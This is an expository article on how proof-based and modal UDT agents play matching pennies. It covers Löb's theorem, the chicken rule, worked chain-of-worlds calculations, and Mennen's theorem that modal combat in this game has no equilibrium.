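# How proof-based agents play matching pennies and other games without pure equilibria

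## Matching pennies, and agents that reason by proof

Matching pennies is a two-player game in which each player chooses heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. It is a standard example of a game with no equilibrium in definite actions, since in every outcome the loser would have won by choosing the other side. A proof-based agent is a program that chooses its action by searching for formal proofs about what it and the other players will do. Decision theorists have studied such agents mainly in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. These agents can reach cooperation there by reading each other's source code. Matching pennies is harder for them because a program without randomness always chooses one definite side,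 and it loses if its opponent can prove which side that is.

Much of the theory comes from researchers at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. After a workshop there in April 2013, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues described the agents and the logic behind them in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). The subject has since become a minor part of MIRI's work. A commenter on Arbital's *Modal combat*, an online introduction, describes contests between such agents as a way to illustrate a few basic concepts of decision theory, and prefers logical inductors (algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements) for current research.

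### The game and its value

The two players are the matcher and the mismatcher, and each plays H or T. The matcher wins if the moves are the same. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. The table lists the matcher's payoff first.

| | Mismatcher plays H | Mismatcher plays T |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher plays H** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Matcher plays T** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

A pure strategy is one definite action. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that no player gains by changing only their own. Matching pennies has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. At (H,H) the mismatcher gains by switching to T, and at the resulting (H,T) the matcher gains by switching to T. At (T,T) the mismatcher gains by switching to H, and at (T,H) the matcher gains by switching to H, which returns the players to (H,H).

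The game has an equilibrium once the players can use mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over actions. Suppose the matcher plays H with probability p and the mismatcher plays H with probability q. The matcher then wins with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If q is above 1/2, the matcher does best by always playing H, but the mismatcher's best reply is then to always play T, which contradicts q being above 1/2. The same argument with the moves exchanged rules out q below 1/2, so q = 1/2, and similar reasoning gives p = 1/2. With these probabilities, each player wins half the time whatever the other does, so neither gains by changing strategy.

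The value of the game to each player is 1/2, the highest expected payoff that a player can guarantee. A matcher who plays H with probability p can guarantee only the smaller of p and 1 − p, because an opponent who learns p will choose the move that is worse for the matcher. A pure strategy therefore guarantees 0. A player who mixes at equal odds can announce the odds without lowering their expected payoff, provided that the result of the coin toss stays hidden, but a deterministic program cannot randomize its move in this way.

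### Programs that read each other

Suppose now that each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program reads the other's source code and outputs a move. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) traces this setting to McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988, and Tennenholtz, who in 2004 studied its Nash equilibria under the name of program equilibrium. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014), LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge that perfect access to source code would be unusual even among artificial agents. They defend the assumption as a limiting case, because players normally have some information about each other beyond the rules of the game, and full access is a reasonable starting point for studying how much such information matters.

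A matcher that has the mismatcher's source code could simulate the mismatcher and copy its move. But if the mismatcher also works by simulation, the simulated mismatcher will simulate the matcher, which will simulate the mismatcher again, and so on, so neither program will ever return a move.

One could instead skip the simulations and look for a pair of moves that is consistent with both programs. Barasz and colleagues credit van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge with an attempt of this kind, but object that many interesting cases have several such pairs or none. Matching pennies has none if the matcher copies the mismatcher's actual move and the mismatcher reverses the matcher's, because the two moves would have to both agree and differ.

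Proof search avoids both difficulties. A proof about the opponent's code is a finite text, and a program can check it mechanically without running that code. Suppose the matcher's code amounts to "play H if there is a proof that the mismatcher plays H, otherwise play T". Then the matcher plays H if and only if such a proof exists. The mismatcher's code yields a similar statement, and the two statements together determine the outcome. The contradiction of the last paragraph does not return, because a move and the existence of a proof of that move are different facts, and one can hold without the other.

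LaVictoire and colleagues idealise the proof search by letting each agent consult an oracle, a device that correctly determines whether a given statement has a proof of any length. They assume unlimited computing power for simplicity and note that versions with bounded proof lengths exist.

### What arithmetic can prove about its own proofs

The agents' proofs are usually written in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Programs and proofs are strings of symbols, and numbers can encode strings, so PA can express statements about programs and about its own proofs. The formula □φ means that φ is provable in PA, and ⊥ stands for a contradiction. So □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. We assume from here on that PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements about the natural numbers. Soundness is a stronger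 property than consistency.

A contradictory theory proves every statement, so if even one statement has no proof in PA, then PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency, written ¬□⊥, unless it is inconsistent. PA therefore never proves that a statement has no proof in PA, because that would amount to proving ¬□⊥. So an agent that reasons in PA can find a proof where one exists, but it can never establish in PA that a search for a proof will fail.

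Logicians get around this limit by adding axioms. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom ¬□⊥, and PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom ¬□□⊥, which is equivalent to the consistency of PA+1.

The theorem at the centre of the subject concerns statements of the form □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, then φ is true". Because PA is sound, every such statement is true, and one might expect PA to prove them all. It does not. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, Leon Henkin asked in 1952 what follows about a sentence that asserts its own provability, and Martin Löb answered him three years later with a more general result. Löb's theorem states that PA proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ itself. In symbols, with ⊢ for "proves":

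If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives a quick argument for this. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to PA as an axiom. The enlarged theory then proves ¬□φ, which means that PA has no proof of φ. PA has no proof of φ exactly when PA together with ¬φ is consistent, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do this. PA together with ¬φ is therefore inconsistent, so PA proves φ.

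Löb's theorem matters for agents because programs that search for proofs about each other soon produce sentences of the form □φ → φ. FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, produces one when it plays a copy of itself, and the theorem then implies that the two cooperate. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces an expository note by Patrick LaVictoire, explains that, more generally, the theorem illustrates the basic self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world it reasons about.

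Working directly in PA is laborious, but Gödel-Löb provability logic (GL) is enough here. It contains the ordinary connectives, the box, and Löb's theorem as an axiom in the form □(□φ → φ) → □φ. As *A primer on provability logic* explains, GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence of that form. GL is also decidable, so a computer can determine whether any given formula is a theorem. This problem is PSPACE-complete, so long formulas can be hard to check, but the formulas that describe agents are mostly short. Two researchers who worked on the 2014 paper wrote a program that computes what two agents do against each other, and they used it to check their examples.

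### Modal agents

A modal agent is an agent that GL can describe. For a game with moves H and T, write [X(Z)=H] for the statement that agent X plays H against opponent Z. Following the definition that Barasz and colleagues give for the Prisoner's Dilemma, X is a modal agent if PA proves, for every opponent Z,

[X(Z)=H] ↔ φ([Z(X)=H], [Z(Y₁)=H], …, [Z(Yₙ)=H]),

where Y₁ to Yₙ are simpler modal agents and φ is a formula of GL in which every mention of another agent's action stands inside a box. Thus X can respond to what is provable about Z's move against X, and about Z's moves against certain test agents, but to nothing else. The rank of X counts the layers of test agents below it. An agent that consults none has rank 0, and the requirement that test agents have lower rank keeps the definitions from running in a circle. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends the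 definition to any finite game by using one formula for each available action, with the condition that GL proves exactly one of them true.

The rule about boxes guarantees that every match has exactly one outcome. No sentence p can satisfy p ↔ ¬p, since it would be both true and false, but Gödel's sentence "I am not provable" satisfies p ↔ ¬□p. In GL, Gödel's sentence is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which does not refer to itself. The fixed point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, extends this to every formula in which p occurs only inside boxes. The equation that makes p equivalent to such a formula always has a solution without self-reference, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. Substituting one agent's formula into the other's produces an equation of this kind. *From halting oracles to modal logic* describes the step before the substitution,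 which is to read a program's source code, write a modal formula for what it does, and make sure that PA proves the two equivalent.

Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent treats any two opponents alike if PA proves that they behave alike. The definition therefore also excludes programs that compare their opponent's text with their own, character by character.

### The chain of worlds

You can find the outcome of a match with pencil and paper, using a row of worlds w0, w1, w2 and so on. The ordinary connectives work as usual within each world, and □φ holds at a world if φ holds at every earlier world.

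No world comes before w0, so every boxed statement is true there, even □⊥. A boxed statement is true at w1 exactly when the statement inside the box is true at w0, and true at w2 exactly when the statement inside is true at both w0 and w1. The contradiction ⊥ is false at every world, so □⊥ is true at w0 and false from w1 onwards, and □□⊥ is true at w0 and w1 and false from w2 onwards.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a tutorial on this kind of reasoning, describes the worlds informally. One world stands for reality, the next for one player imagining the opponent, and the one after that for the imagined opponent imagining the player. In the numbering used here, a step down to an earlier world goes one level further into the imagining, which stops at w0. Logicians use more general arrangements of worlds, called Kripke frames, which may branch. Branching makes no difference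 for formulas without free variables, such as those that describe a finished match, because their truth at a world depends only on how many levels lie beneath it.

The move an agent settles on along the chain is the move it really makes. A boxed statement starts out true and can change its truth value at most once, because after the inner statement fails at some world, the boxed statement is false at every later world. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* shows that a modal agent's move must eventually stop changing, since it depends on finitely many boxed statements. The value on which a boxed statement settles is also its actual value. If φ holds at every world in the chain, GL proves φ and so does PA, so □φ is true. If φ fails at some world, PA has no proof of φ because PA is sound, so □φ is false. The moves at early worlds are only steps in the calculation.

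Löb's theorem is easy to check on the chain. Suppose □φ → φ holds at every world. At w0, □φ is true, so φ is true. At w1, every earlier world satisfies φ, so □φ is true and φ follows. The same step repeats at w2 and every later world.

### Two small matches

The matches in this part are new calculations, and a reader can check each entry from the rows above it. All the agents have rank 0.

In the first match, the matcher plays H if it can prove that the mismatcher plays H, and otherwise plays T. The mismatcher plays H if it can prove that the matcher plays T, and otherwise plays T. An agent's default action is the one it takes when its proof search finds nothing it can use, so both agents here default to T.

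| World | □(mismatcher plays H) | □(matcher plays T) | Matcher | Mismatcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w0 | true | true | H | H |
| w1 | true | false | H | T |
| w2 | false | false | T | T |
| w3 and later | false | false | T | T |

At w0 both boxed statements are true, so both agents play H. At w1 the matcher's condition still holds because the mismatcher played H at w0, but the mismatcher's condition fails because the matcher did not play T at w0, so the mismatcher plays T. At w2 the matcher's condition also fails because the mismatcher played T at w1. A boxed statement that has become false stays false, so the moves remain (T,T) from w2 on and the matcher wins.

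In the second match, the matcher is the same, but the mismatcher now plays T if it can prove that the matcher plays H, and otherwise plays H.

| World | □(mismatcher plays H) | □(matcher plays H) | Matcher | Mismatcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w0 | true | true | H | T |
| w1 | false | true | T | T |
| w2 | false | false | T | H |
| w3 and later | false | false | T | H |

This time the moves settle at (T,H) and the mismatcher wins.

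The two mismatchers differ less than their wording suggests. If PA proves what the matcher plays, both make the winning reply, which is T against H and H against T. They differ only in what they play when PA proves nothing about the matcher's move. PA proves nothing about it in either match, so all the agents play their defaults, and the defaults alone determine who wins.

The first mismatcher loses because it cannot find a proof that the matcher plays T. With such a proof, it would play H and win. The matcher does play T, but it does so because its own search fails, and PA cannot prove that a search fails. In the notation of GL, the matcher's T in the first match is equivalent to ¬□□⊥, which is an axiom of PA+2 but cannot be proved in PA. The same obstacle appears in the simplest matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the discussion below *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*,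 its author reports surprise at needing a consistency assumption even to show that a version of FairBot defects against a program that always defects.

Letting the first mismatcher search for proofs in PA+2 does not help it. Its condition for playing H becomes □(¬□□⊥ → the matcher plays T). The antecedent is false at w0 and w1, so the mismatcher now plays H at w0, w1 and w2. The matcher's condition therefore also holds for longer, and the matcher plays H through w3. The mismatcher's condition fails at w3, because at w2 the antecedent is true while the matcher still plays H. The mismatcher switches to T at w3, the matcher follows at w4, and the moves again settle at (T,T). PA+2 proves that the matcher plays T against the original mismatcher, but changing the mismatcher also changes when the matcher plays T, and PA+2 cannot prove that the matcher plays T against the new one.

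Changing a default, by contrast, does reverse the result, and the matcher's author can do this as easily as the mismatcher's. A matcher with default H plays T if it can prove that the mismatcher plays T, and otherwise plays H. Swapping H and T in the tables above shows that this matcher beats the mismatcher with default H and loses to the one with default T. Across the four pairings, the matcher wins when the defaults agree and the mismatcher wins when they differ, so two authors choosing defaults for their agents are themselves playing matching pennies.

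## Utility maximisers that search for proofs: the view that they are built for one player

The programs in the two small matches follow fixed rules, each of which names a statement to try to prove and a move to make if a proof exists, so someone has to find a suitable rule for every new game. A more general program would read a description of the game and its payoffs and work out which action has the highest payoff. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev 2011) describes such a program, based on an idea that Slepnev shares with Vladimir Nesov. It does well as the only agent in a known environment. Matching pennies is a hard test of whether it also does well when the environment contains a second agent of the same kind.

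The main idea of updateless decision theory (UDT) is that an agent should ask what would follow if its decision algorithm had a certain output everywhere it runs. Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky reached this idea independently. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, illustrate it with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two exact copies. Because the copies always produce the same output, the algorithm is in effect choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and it chooses cooperation.

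"Would follow" is hard to define for a deterministic program. The program has only one output, so any statement that begins "if the program had a different output" has a false antecedent. In logic, such a statement is true whatever its conclusion.

### The agent with a halting oracle

Slepnev models the whole situation as a program U, which returns a payoff. The agent is a program A inside U, and A can read the source code of both. Both programs may consult a halting oracle, which determines whether a given program ever stops. It can do the work of an oracle for proofs, because a program that lists proofs until it finds one of φ stops exactly when φ is provable. The agent uses it only for this purpose, in three steps:

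1. For each action a, ask whether PA proves that A does not take a. If it does, take a at once.
2. For each action a, find a payoff u such that PA proves "if A takes a, then U returns u". If some action has no such payoff, give up without choosing.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

Step 1 is the chicken rule. It is never triggered if PA is sound, because if PA proved that A does not take a, then A would take a, and PA would have proved a falsehood. The rule is useful because it guarantees that PA cannot prove, of any action, that the agent will not take it.

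Slepnev tests the agent on Newcomb's problem. A perfect predictor has prepared two boxes, and the agent may take either the second box alone or both. The first box always holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if the predictor predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In the program U, the prediction and the choice are two calls to the same program A.

The proof that the agent takes one box has two parts. First, PA can derive from the code of U, without analysing A, that taking one box returns $1,000,000 and taking both returns $1,000. This works because U calls A once to fill the boxes and again to pay out.

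Second, PA proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose it also proved that taking one box returns $42. Since U cannot return two different amounts, PA would then prove that A does not take one box. By the chicken rule, A would take one box, so PA would have proved something false, which a sound theory cannot do. The same argument applies to taking both boxes. A therefore finds only the two correct payoffs in step 2 and takes one box in step 3.

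This argument assumes that PA is sound, so PA cannot carry it out. In the discussion under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev suggests that something like ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, would be strong enough. PA cannot even prove which action the agent takes. If PA proved that A takes one box, it would also prove that A does not take both, and the chicken rule would make A take both.

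### Spurious proofs and the choice between 5 and 10 dollars

Without the chicken rule, a proof-searching agent's own reasoning can lead it to choose a worse option. *UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) explains how this happens in a simple universe that pays 5 if the agent takes action a5 and 10 if it takes a10. The agent looks for one provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the higher one. PA can prove both of the correct payoffs, so one would expect the agent to take a10.

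Suppose, however, that when the agent considers a10, it looks for a proof of "if I take a10, I get 0" before it looks for a proof of the correct payoff. PA can then reason as follows:

- Assume that PA proves that the agent takes a5.
- PA then also proves that the agent does not take a10.
- Any statement beginning "if the agent takes a10" is then provable, including "if the agent takes a10, it gets 0".
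- The agent finds this proof first, compares 5 with 0, and takes a5.

So PA proves that if it is provable that the agent takes a5, then the agent takes a5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes a5, and since PA is sound, the agent does take it. The statement about a10 is called a spurious proof, or spurious counterfactual. It is true only because the agent never takes a10, and the agent rejects a10 because it found that statement.

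The argument works only if the agent's search order is provable in PA. Benson-Tilsen points out that the argument cannot work for every order, since the same reasoning would then show that the agent takes a10 as well.

The chicken rule blocks the second step, because if PA proved that the agent does not take a10, the agent would take a10 immediately. The table below is a new calculation that follows three agents in the same universe along the chain of worlds. The agent in the first column searches for "a10 pays 0" before any other payoff for a10, and for "a5 pays 5" before any other payoff for a5. The agent in the second column does the same but applies the chicken rule first, to a5 and then to a10. The last column shows modal UDT, which the next part defines.

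| World | No chicken rule | With the chicken rule | Modal UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| w0 | a5 | a5 | a5 |
| w1 | a5 | a10 | a10 |
| w2 and later | a5 | a10 | a10 |

In the first column, the agent never takes a10, so nothing refutes the statement that a10 pays 0. In the second column, the agent takes a5 at w0, where every statement counts as provable. At w1 it still counts as provable that the agent does not take a10, so the chicken rule makes it take a10. It receives 10, which refutes the spurious statement that a10 pays 0 at every later world. From w2 on, the rule no longer applies, and the agent takes a10 because it has found the correct payoffs.

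Benson-Tilsen also shows that, in his model, the agent's choice is determined by the true payoff of each action and the payoff the agent looks for first. The only order that guarantees the best payoff in every such universe starts, for each action, with the highest payoff that could occur. This has the same effect as the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent does not take some action, the agent would credit that action with the highest payoff and would have to choose an action credited with that payoff. Either the agent would then receive the highest payoff, or PA would have proved something false.

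He is not fully satisfied with the chicken rule. It works by limiting what the agent can prove about itself, which looks like sabotage. He does not know whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities, and it can lead the agent to odd conclusions about actions it does not take.

### Modal UDT

Modal UDT builds the better search order into the agent and drops the explicit chicken rule. It ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it goes through the available actions in a fixed order and checks whether PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome". It takes the first action for which there is such a proof. If there is none for any action and outcome, it takes its default action, which in Soares and Fallenstein's version is the first action on the list.

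For a game with moves H and T and outcomes "win" and "lose", an agent X that checks H before T and has default H satisfies

[X plays H] ↔ □(H → win) ∨ (¬□(T → win) ∧ (□(H → lose) ∨ ¬□(T → lose))).

Here "H → win" means "if X plays H, X wins", and similarly for the others. Every mention of a move on the right-hand side is inside a box, so the chain of worlds determines X's move against any modal opponent.

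In his slides *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, Slepnev applies the same search to Newcomb's problem. The agent first looks for a proof that taking one box yields the contents of both, and then for a proof that taking both boxes does. If it finds neither, it looks for a proof that taking one box yields the million. On the chain, it takes one box at w0, which refutes the first statement, and both boxes at w1, which refutes the second. From w2 on, it takes one box because it can prove that this yields the million.

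Soares and Fallenstein note that the protection against spurious proofs covers only an agent's search over its own actions. Their example is a program that always takes the action Low, although its options also include High, which gives the best outcome, and Med, which gives the middling one. If the search is used to find this program's best action, it will recommend Med if it considers Med before High. PA proves that the program does not take Med, so it also proves that taking Med would give the best outcome.

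### In what sense modal UDT is optimal

The optimality result for modal UDT applies to decision problems that are provably extensional, meaning that GL proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. Each action in such a problem has one outcome, although it may be hard to prove which outcome that is.

The theorem states that for every provably extensional problem there is a true axiom φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA plus φ, gets the best outcome any agent can get. To prove this, let φ state the true contents of the table, and let a be an action that leads to the best attainable outcome. PA plus φ proves "if I take a, I get that outcome", so the search stops at this statement unless it has already stopped at a proof that some action b leads to an outcome at least as good. The agent takes the action named in the proof it finds, and it gets the proved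 outcome because PA plus φ proves only true statements.

Choosing the axiom does not require knowing the table. With a strong enough consistency assumption, GL can prove or disprove every formula without free variables. So for each problem there is some number n for which PA+n is strong enough, and any larger number also works. Suppose a problem rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it is not. PA cannot prove that action 1 earns the reward, but PA+1 can, and modal UDT with PA+1 takes action 1.

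For every provably extensional problem there is an axiom that makes modal UDT optimal, but no single version of modal UDT is optimal on all such problems. For any version, one can construct a problem that computes what that version would do and punishes any agent that takes the same action. That version is always punished, while a simple agent that always takes the other action gets the reward. A version with a stronger theory can also get the reward, but a different problem can be constructed to punish it in the same way.

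The theorem also covers environments that run the agent, but not environments that act on proofs about it. Consider two environments with the same two actions, a and b. The first gives the reward exactly when PA proves that the agent takes a, and the second exactly when PA proves that it takes b. An agent that always takes a wins in the first, and an agent that always takes b wins in the second, but no modal decision procedure wins in both. To win, a procedure must provably take the rewarded action, so it must take that action at every world, including w0. Every boxed statement is true at w0, so the procedure takes the same action there in both environments.

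An opponent that searches for proofs, such as FairBot, is an environment of this kind. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee in a game between two proof-searching agents, although modal UDT is still well defined there and one can calculate what it does.

### Modal UDT against modal UDT in matching pennies

The following calculation is new. Both players use modal UDT with proofs in PA. Each checks the winning outcome before the losing one and, within an outcome, H before T. Each pair lists the matcher's move first.

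Each conditional is false for exactly one pair of moves. For example, "If the matcher plays H, it wins" is false only at (H,T). Once that pair has occurred at some world, the conditional is no longer provable at any later world. The table lists each player's checks in order. "Yes" means the conditional counts as provable at that world, and bold type marks the conditional the player acts on.

| Check | Refuted by | w0 | w1 | w2 | w3 | w4 and later |
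|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher: H → win | (H,T) | **yes** | **yes** | no | no | no |
| Matcher: T → win | (T,H) | yes | yes | **yes** | **yes** | no |
| Matcher: H → lose | (H,H) | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Matcher: T → lose | (T,T) | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mismatcher: H → win | (H,H) | **yes** | no | no | no | no |
| Mismatcher: T → win | (T,T) | yes | **yes** | **yes** | no | no |
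| Mismatcher: H → lose | (T,H) | yes | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| Mismatcher: T → lose | (H,T) | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Moves | | (H,H) | (H,T) | (T,T) | (T,H) | defaults |

At w0 every conditional counts as provable, so both players act on their first check and play H. The matcher wins, so the mismatcher's premise that H wins for it is false. At w1 the mismatcher therefore switches to T, while the matcher stays with H and loses. At w2 the matcher also switches to T and wins again. At w3 the mismatcher can no longer prove that either move wins, but it can still prove that H loses. It acts on that proof and plays H, which happens to win against the matcher's T.

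By w4 all four pairs of moves have occurred. Together they refute all eight conditionals, so none is provable. From then on both players take their defaults, which are their real moves.

As in the two small matches, the winner depends only on the defaults. If both players use the version whose default is the first action on the list, both play H and the matcher wins. In every case the loser gets 0, although the value of the game to each player is 1/2. Neither the winner nor the loser finds a proof about the consequences of its real move.

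This result holds whichever move each player checks first. If the mismatcher checks T before H and the matcher keeps its order, the moves run through (H,T), (T,T), (T,H) and (H,H), and both players again reach their defaults at w4. Swapping H and T throughout covers the other two combinations of orders. Giving both players the same stronger theory only delays the result. If both search in PA+n, they play (H,H) from w0 through wn, and the rest of the sequence follows as before, n worlds later.

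Giving the players theories of different strength can change the result, and not always in favour of the player with the stronger theory. Suppose both players default to T, so that the matcher wins when both use PA. If the matcher then switches to PA+1 while the mismatcher keeps PA, the moves from w0 to w3 stay the same. But the extra axiom of PA+1 is false at w0, so the pair (H,H) at that world is no longer a counterexample to the matcher's conditionals. At w4 the only conditional the matcher can still prove is "if I play H, I lose". Modal UDT acts on any outcome it can prove, even the worst one, before it uses its default. The matcher therefore plays H against the mismatcher's default T and loses at w4 and every later world.

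### The same game with an explicit chicken rule

Slepnev and Nesov's original agent behaves differently in matching pennies. This is again a new calculation. Suppose both players apply the chicken rule to H before T and choose H when two actions have equal payoffs. At w0 it counts as provable that neither player plays H, so the rule makes both play H. At w1 neither player has yet played T at any world, so the rule makes both play T. From w2 on, the rule is inactive.

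The only pairs so far are (H,H) and (T,T). The matcher can therefore prove that it wins with either move, and the mismatcher can prove that it loses with either move. Both break the tie by playing H, so the moves stay at (H,H) and the matcher wins.

In this match neither player gives up at step 2. PA cannot prove which move either player makes, but it proves that the two moves agree. Commenters on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* explained such agreement by showing that PA can prove, for agents of this kind, that if the chicken rule applies to one player's first action, it applies to every player's. They later found a similar result for the second action when there are only two.

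The agreement still gives the mismatcher no way to win. If the mismatcher's programmer reverses the order in which it applies the rule and has it choose T in a tie, the moves at w0 and w1 become (H,T) and (T,H). PA then proves that the moves always differ, and the mismatcher wins at (H,T). The order of the checks now decides the game, as the defaults did for modal UDT.

### Whether game theory can follow from decision theory

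Below the 2011 post, Slepnev wrote that his result extended to the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players are identical, but that he had no good solution for other cases. In his slides, he lists several agents proving things about each other as a subject for further work, along with the effect of such "proof warfare" on cooperation, bargaining and blackmail.

About seven years after the post, he drew a stronger conclusion. He expected two such reasoners to be unpredictable to each other, so that neither could prove enough about the consequences of its actions to choose one. In his view, modal UDT is for a single player. He added that people should give up hope of getting game theory from a single-player decision theory without further work.

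A decision theory for one player tells an agent how to choose when it can work out how the outcome depends on its action. In matching pennies between two such agents, that relationship depends on the opponent's choice, which in turn depends on what the opponent can work out about the agent. A conclusion that helps one player gives the other a reason to change its move. In the sequence from w0 to w3, this happens until no conclusions remain. The case for the view that these agents are built for one player does not rest on a weakness of PA.

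A better search could not remove the difficulty for both roles at once. If a deterministic procedure plays both matcher and mismatcher and always chooses a move, it wins in one role and loses in the other, whatever theory it uses. Telling it to choose the best action does not determine which role should win. Game theory deals with this by looking for a Nash equilibrium, which in matching pennies requires mixed strategies. Modal UDT does not look for an equilibrium or randomise.

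Others have hoped to avoid a separate theory of games. On this view, another player is a part of the environment that contains a decision procedure. Soares and Fallenstein want a procedure that identifies the best available action in every setting, including those with several agents and no clear boundary between an agent and its surroundings. They write that game theory "informs, but does not define, this area of research". The proof-based approach seems well suited to this aim, because the agent does not need to be told which parts of the environment are players or copies of itself. Its proofs about the outcome can cover them wherever they occur.

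In the discussion where Slepnev gave his later view, another participant defended the hope by citing Barasz and colleagues, whose agents have no built-in concept of equilibrium. Yet these agents cooperate in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with opponents whose source code differs from their own, and they never cooperate with an opponent that defects. Modal UDT can also reach mutual cooperation in some versions of that game. These results are good evidence that proofs about another player can be useful when both players gain from the same result, but weaker evidence about matching pennies, where no result is good for both.

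The calculation for modal UDT counts against one specific form of the hope. If the environment includes a second modal UDT agent that wants the opposite outcome, one can still write the environment as a program and search for proofs about it, but the search finds nothing. Soares and Fallenstein anticipate this limitation, warning that PA may be too weak for the necessary proofs if other agents are searching for proofs about what UDT will do. Adding the same consistency axioms for both players does not help in this game, although such axioms are enough for every provably extensional problem.

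The calculation does not count against treating every opponent as part of the environment. Against a mismatcher that always plays H, modal UDT proves that H wins, plays it, and gets 1. In the chicken-rule match, the agents can prove that their moves agree, so Slepnev's prediction of mutual unpredictability does not hold for every proof-based maximiser.

It also doesn't rule out a single-player theory that uses probabilities. Modal UDT cannot represent the belief that the opponent is equally likely to play H or T. When it finds no proof, it plays its default move without comparing the expected payoffs of the two moves. Benson-Tilsen sees the problem of spurious proofs as a reason to study reasoning under logical uncertainty, in which an agent can be unsure of statements that follow from its beliefs. Such an agent might correctly value its position in matching pennies at 1/2, but if it is still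 deterministic, an opponent that can compute its final move will beat it.

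## Choosing which deterministic agent to submit: why there is no equilibrium

A deterministic agent cannot play heads half the time, but its author can randomly choose which agent to submit. In the two small matches, this is enough to guarantee the value of the game, which is 1/2. Each author had two agents to choose from, one for each default, and the matcher won when the defaults agreed. An author who picks the default by tossing a fair coin therefore wins half the time, whatever the other author picks.

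The only Nash equilibrium of the ordinary one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. When the players submit modal agents instead of moves, there are equilibria in which both cooperate. Alex Mennen asks in *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* whether other games improve in the same way, and matching pennies is his first example of one that doesn't.

Mennen's post dates from about 2017. In February of that year, Scott Garrabrant wrote in *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* that MIRI's work on the foundations of agency had moved from proofs to probabilistic prediction over the previous year or so. A reader of Mennen's post called modal combat "increasingly deprecated", partly because of problems Mennen had pointed out.

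### Modal agents for any finite game

Barasz and colleagues defined modal agents for a game in which both players have the same two actions. In other games the players can have different roles and different numbers of actions, so each of Mennen's agents has a fixed role, such as matcher or mismatcher.

An agent has a finite list of questions about the other players. Each question is whether a particular player would take a particular action if a particular agent played in the questioner's place. That agent can be the questioner itself or a modal agent of lower rank with the same role. For example, a matcher might ask whether the mismatcher plays H against it, and also whether the mismatcher plays H against a matcher that always plays T. The agent's formulas then determine its action from what is provable about the answers. Mennen does not let an agent replace the other players with test agents,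 mainly to keep the definition short, and he notes that allowing this would change nothing in the post.

In the modal combat version of a game, each player submits a modal agent for their role and receives that agent's payoff. Mennen first looks for strong Nash equilibria, in which no group of players can all gain by switching together while the others keep their strategies. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has none, because both players gain by switching together from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Its modal combat version has several. In one, one player submits FairBot and the other submits PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector.

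In matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the two can never gain together, and any Nash equilibrium would be a strong one. But the modal combat version has no Nash equilibrium, even if the players choose their agents at random.

### The theorem and its proof

Mennen's theorem is that for every probability distribution over modal agents that one player might use, and every ε > 0, the other player has a single modal agent that wins with probability greater than 1 − ε. The proof has three steps.

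**A modal agent's move eventually stops changing.** Each boxed statement changes truth value at most once along the chain of worlds, so an agent whose move depends on k of them changes its move at most k times. This holds for any sequence of opponent moves, including sequences that no modal agent could produce.

The opponent can, however, influence when the changes happen. For example, the matcher from the two small matches plays H if it can prove that the mismatcher plays H, and otherwise plays T. If the mismatcher plays H up to w999 and T from w1000 on, the matcher plays H through w1000 and switches to T at w1001. Its move changes only once, but a different opponent could make that change happen arbitrarily late.

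**For any finite set of agents, some agent beats every one of them.** Mennen starts with a program he calls PerseveranceBot. Its move at w0 can be either H or T. At each later world, it plays the move that would have beaten its opponent's move at the previous world. As the matcher, it copies the mismatcher's last move, and as the mismatcher, it reverses the matcher's. It always ends up beating a modal agent, because the modal agent's move eventually stops changing and PerseveranceBot settles on the winning reply one world later.

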